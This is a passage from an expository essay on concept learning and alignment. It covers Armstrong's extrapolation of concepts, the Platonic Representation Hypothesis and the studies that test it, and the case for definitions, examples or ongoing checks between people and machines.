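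Usually, too many features could have earned the reward to list them all. In a picture of one zero above another, every curve of each digit is a candidate. New pictures narrow the list by showing which features occur separately. If the system often encounters a zero above a one, it has reason to find out whether the top digit or the bottom one matters, but not whether the left half of each curve does.

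This seems a sensible way to find the right question, though it doesn't answer that question. Someone still has to say that smiles matter more than labels. Armstrong believes that "actual people being happy" would be among the simplest candidates for a system with a good model of the world, but he says that he hasn't proved this and that no theory guarantees success. His hopeful example is the slow extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote the phrase didn't intend.

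### Whether all learners end up with the same map

If every capable learner arrived at the same concepts, there would be less need to align them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things; in this analogy, pictures and sentences are different shadows of one world. They suggest three causes: few representations are good for many tasks at once, bigger networks are better at finding them, and networks favour simple solutions.

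The argument has a mathematical version for an idealised world in which each event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. Certain networks learn to make the similarity of two items a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose horses and stables each appear 10% of the time and appear together 4% of the time. The fraction is 0.04 ÷ 0.01, or 4, whether the network counts pictures or sentences, so both networks arrive at the same similarity. Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one like this. A photograph of a horse has countless possible captions, and it is hard to see what picture would match "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues' own paper.

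Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real networks, using 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, so two matches out of ten give 0.2. Chance would give about 0.01. Scores were higher for better language models, but the highest was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

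Evidence from text alone is more impressive. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns to translate one model's vectors for passages of text into another model's. No passage in its training data had vectors from both models. For many pairs of models, the translated vector was closer to the correct one than to any of about 8,000 others at least 95% of the time. This weakens the answer that Fodor and Lepore could give to Churchland, because nobody had told the program which vectors matched. The method was much less reliable on medical records, which were unlike its training text. Its success rate there was 1% for one pair of models and 100% for another pair whose vectors had been easy to match from the start.

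The agreement between pictures and text is limited. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks score higher on some measures of agreement even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated. They shuffled the pairs to find the scores expected by chance, then corrected for them. After the correction, the trend towards a common overall layout largely disappeared, although the same items still tended to be neighbours in different networks.

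Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 pictures are too few. If the set contains only one other car, both models will pick it as the nearest neighbour of a car. With more to choose from, the vision model may pick a car seen from the same angle while the language model picks a car of the same make. Increasing the set to 15 million pictures lowered the score from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Agreement between pictures and text held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the set, always including the nearest 1%. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newest language models also no longer followed the trend towards closer agreement with vision.

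Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend for newer models by using better captions. With careful human-written descriptions, a language model's score on a test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.66 with its agreement with a vision model, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Agreement rose above 0.3 for some pairs, still well below the roughly 0.5 between two models of the same kind. But this study also used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, about the nearest 1%, and Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement in that range too. The two results are compatible, since better language models seem to agree more with vision models about broad kinds of thing, but nobody has shown that they agree about fine distinctions.

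People often need to share fine distinctions. Two systems can both place wolves near dogs and still differ on whether a rule about dogs covers a wolf hybrid. Models can also converge with one another without converging with people. Leading models' associations with abstract words were much more similar to one another's than to people's.

Even perfect agreement between representations would not settle what they are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis doesn't adequately explain what gives a representation its content, and that some of the measured agreement may come from accidental correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share a structure of meanings but denies that they are converging on an underlying reality.

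### Definitions, examples and checks

Each view of concepts suggests a different way to give a machine a concept that people already have. On the classical theory, a person should write a definition. This is the best method for "prime number" or "over 18", and it lets anyone check the machine's work. But the writer has to foresee every dimension that will matter, and some concepts may have no definition. Sotala makes this point about well-being and rights in a 2015 abstract published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute. He suggests building machines that form concepts by rules like those the human brain uses, so that they might arrive at similar concepts.

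If concepts are prototypes or sets of remembered examples, the person should supply examples. Their variety matters more than their number. A thousand examples of wolves in snow fit "wolf" and "snow" equally well, and a few of wolves on grass and dogs in snow would do more to separate the two. But examples can't separate features that nobody has yet thought of separating, such as the third dimension in Sotala's puzzle.

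On the theory theory, the person should also explain what the concept is for, as with the fence around the pond. An externalist would want the machine to take a word to mean what the community or its experts mean by it, and to accept correction as Burge's patient does about "arthritis". That works only if the experts have already settled the case, and they hadn't when the first aircraft flew over farms.

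On the dynamic view, no definition or set of examples will fix a concept for every later use, so people and machines have to keep checking that they understand each other. The partners with the abstract figures could do this easily because their mistakes did no harm. A machine that acts quickly or on a large scale may do harm before anyone notices the misunderstanding. People are also unlikely to start checking if they assume that most others already agree with them.

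It therefore makes sense for the machine to ask some of the questions. It can ask when the readings that remain plausible would lead to different actions, since it can't ask about every possible reading of every word. It should ask before taking an action that can't be undone.
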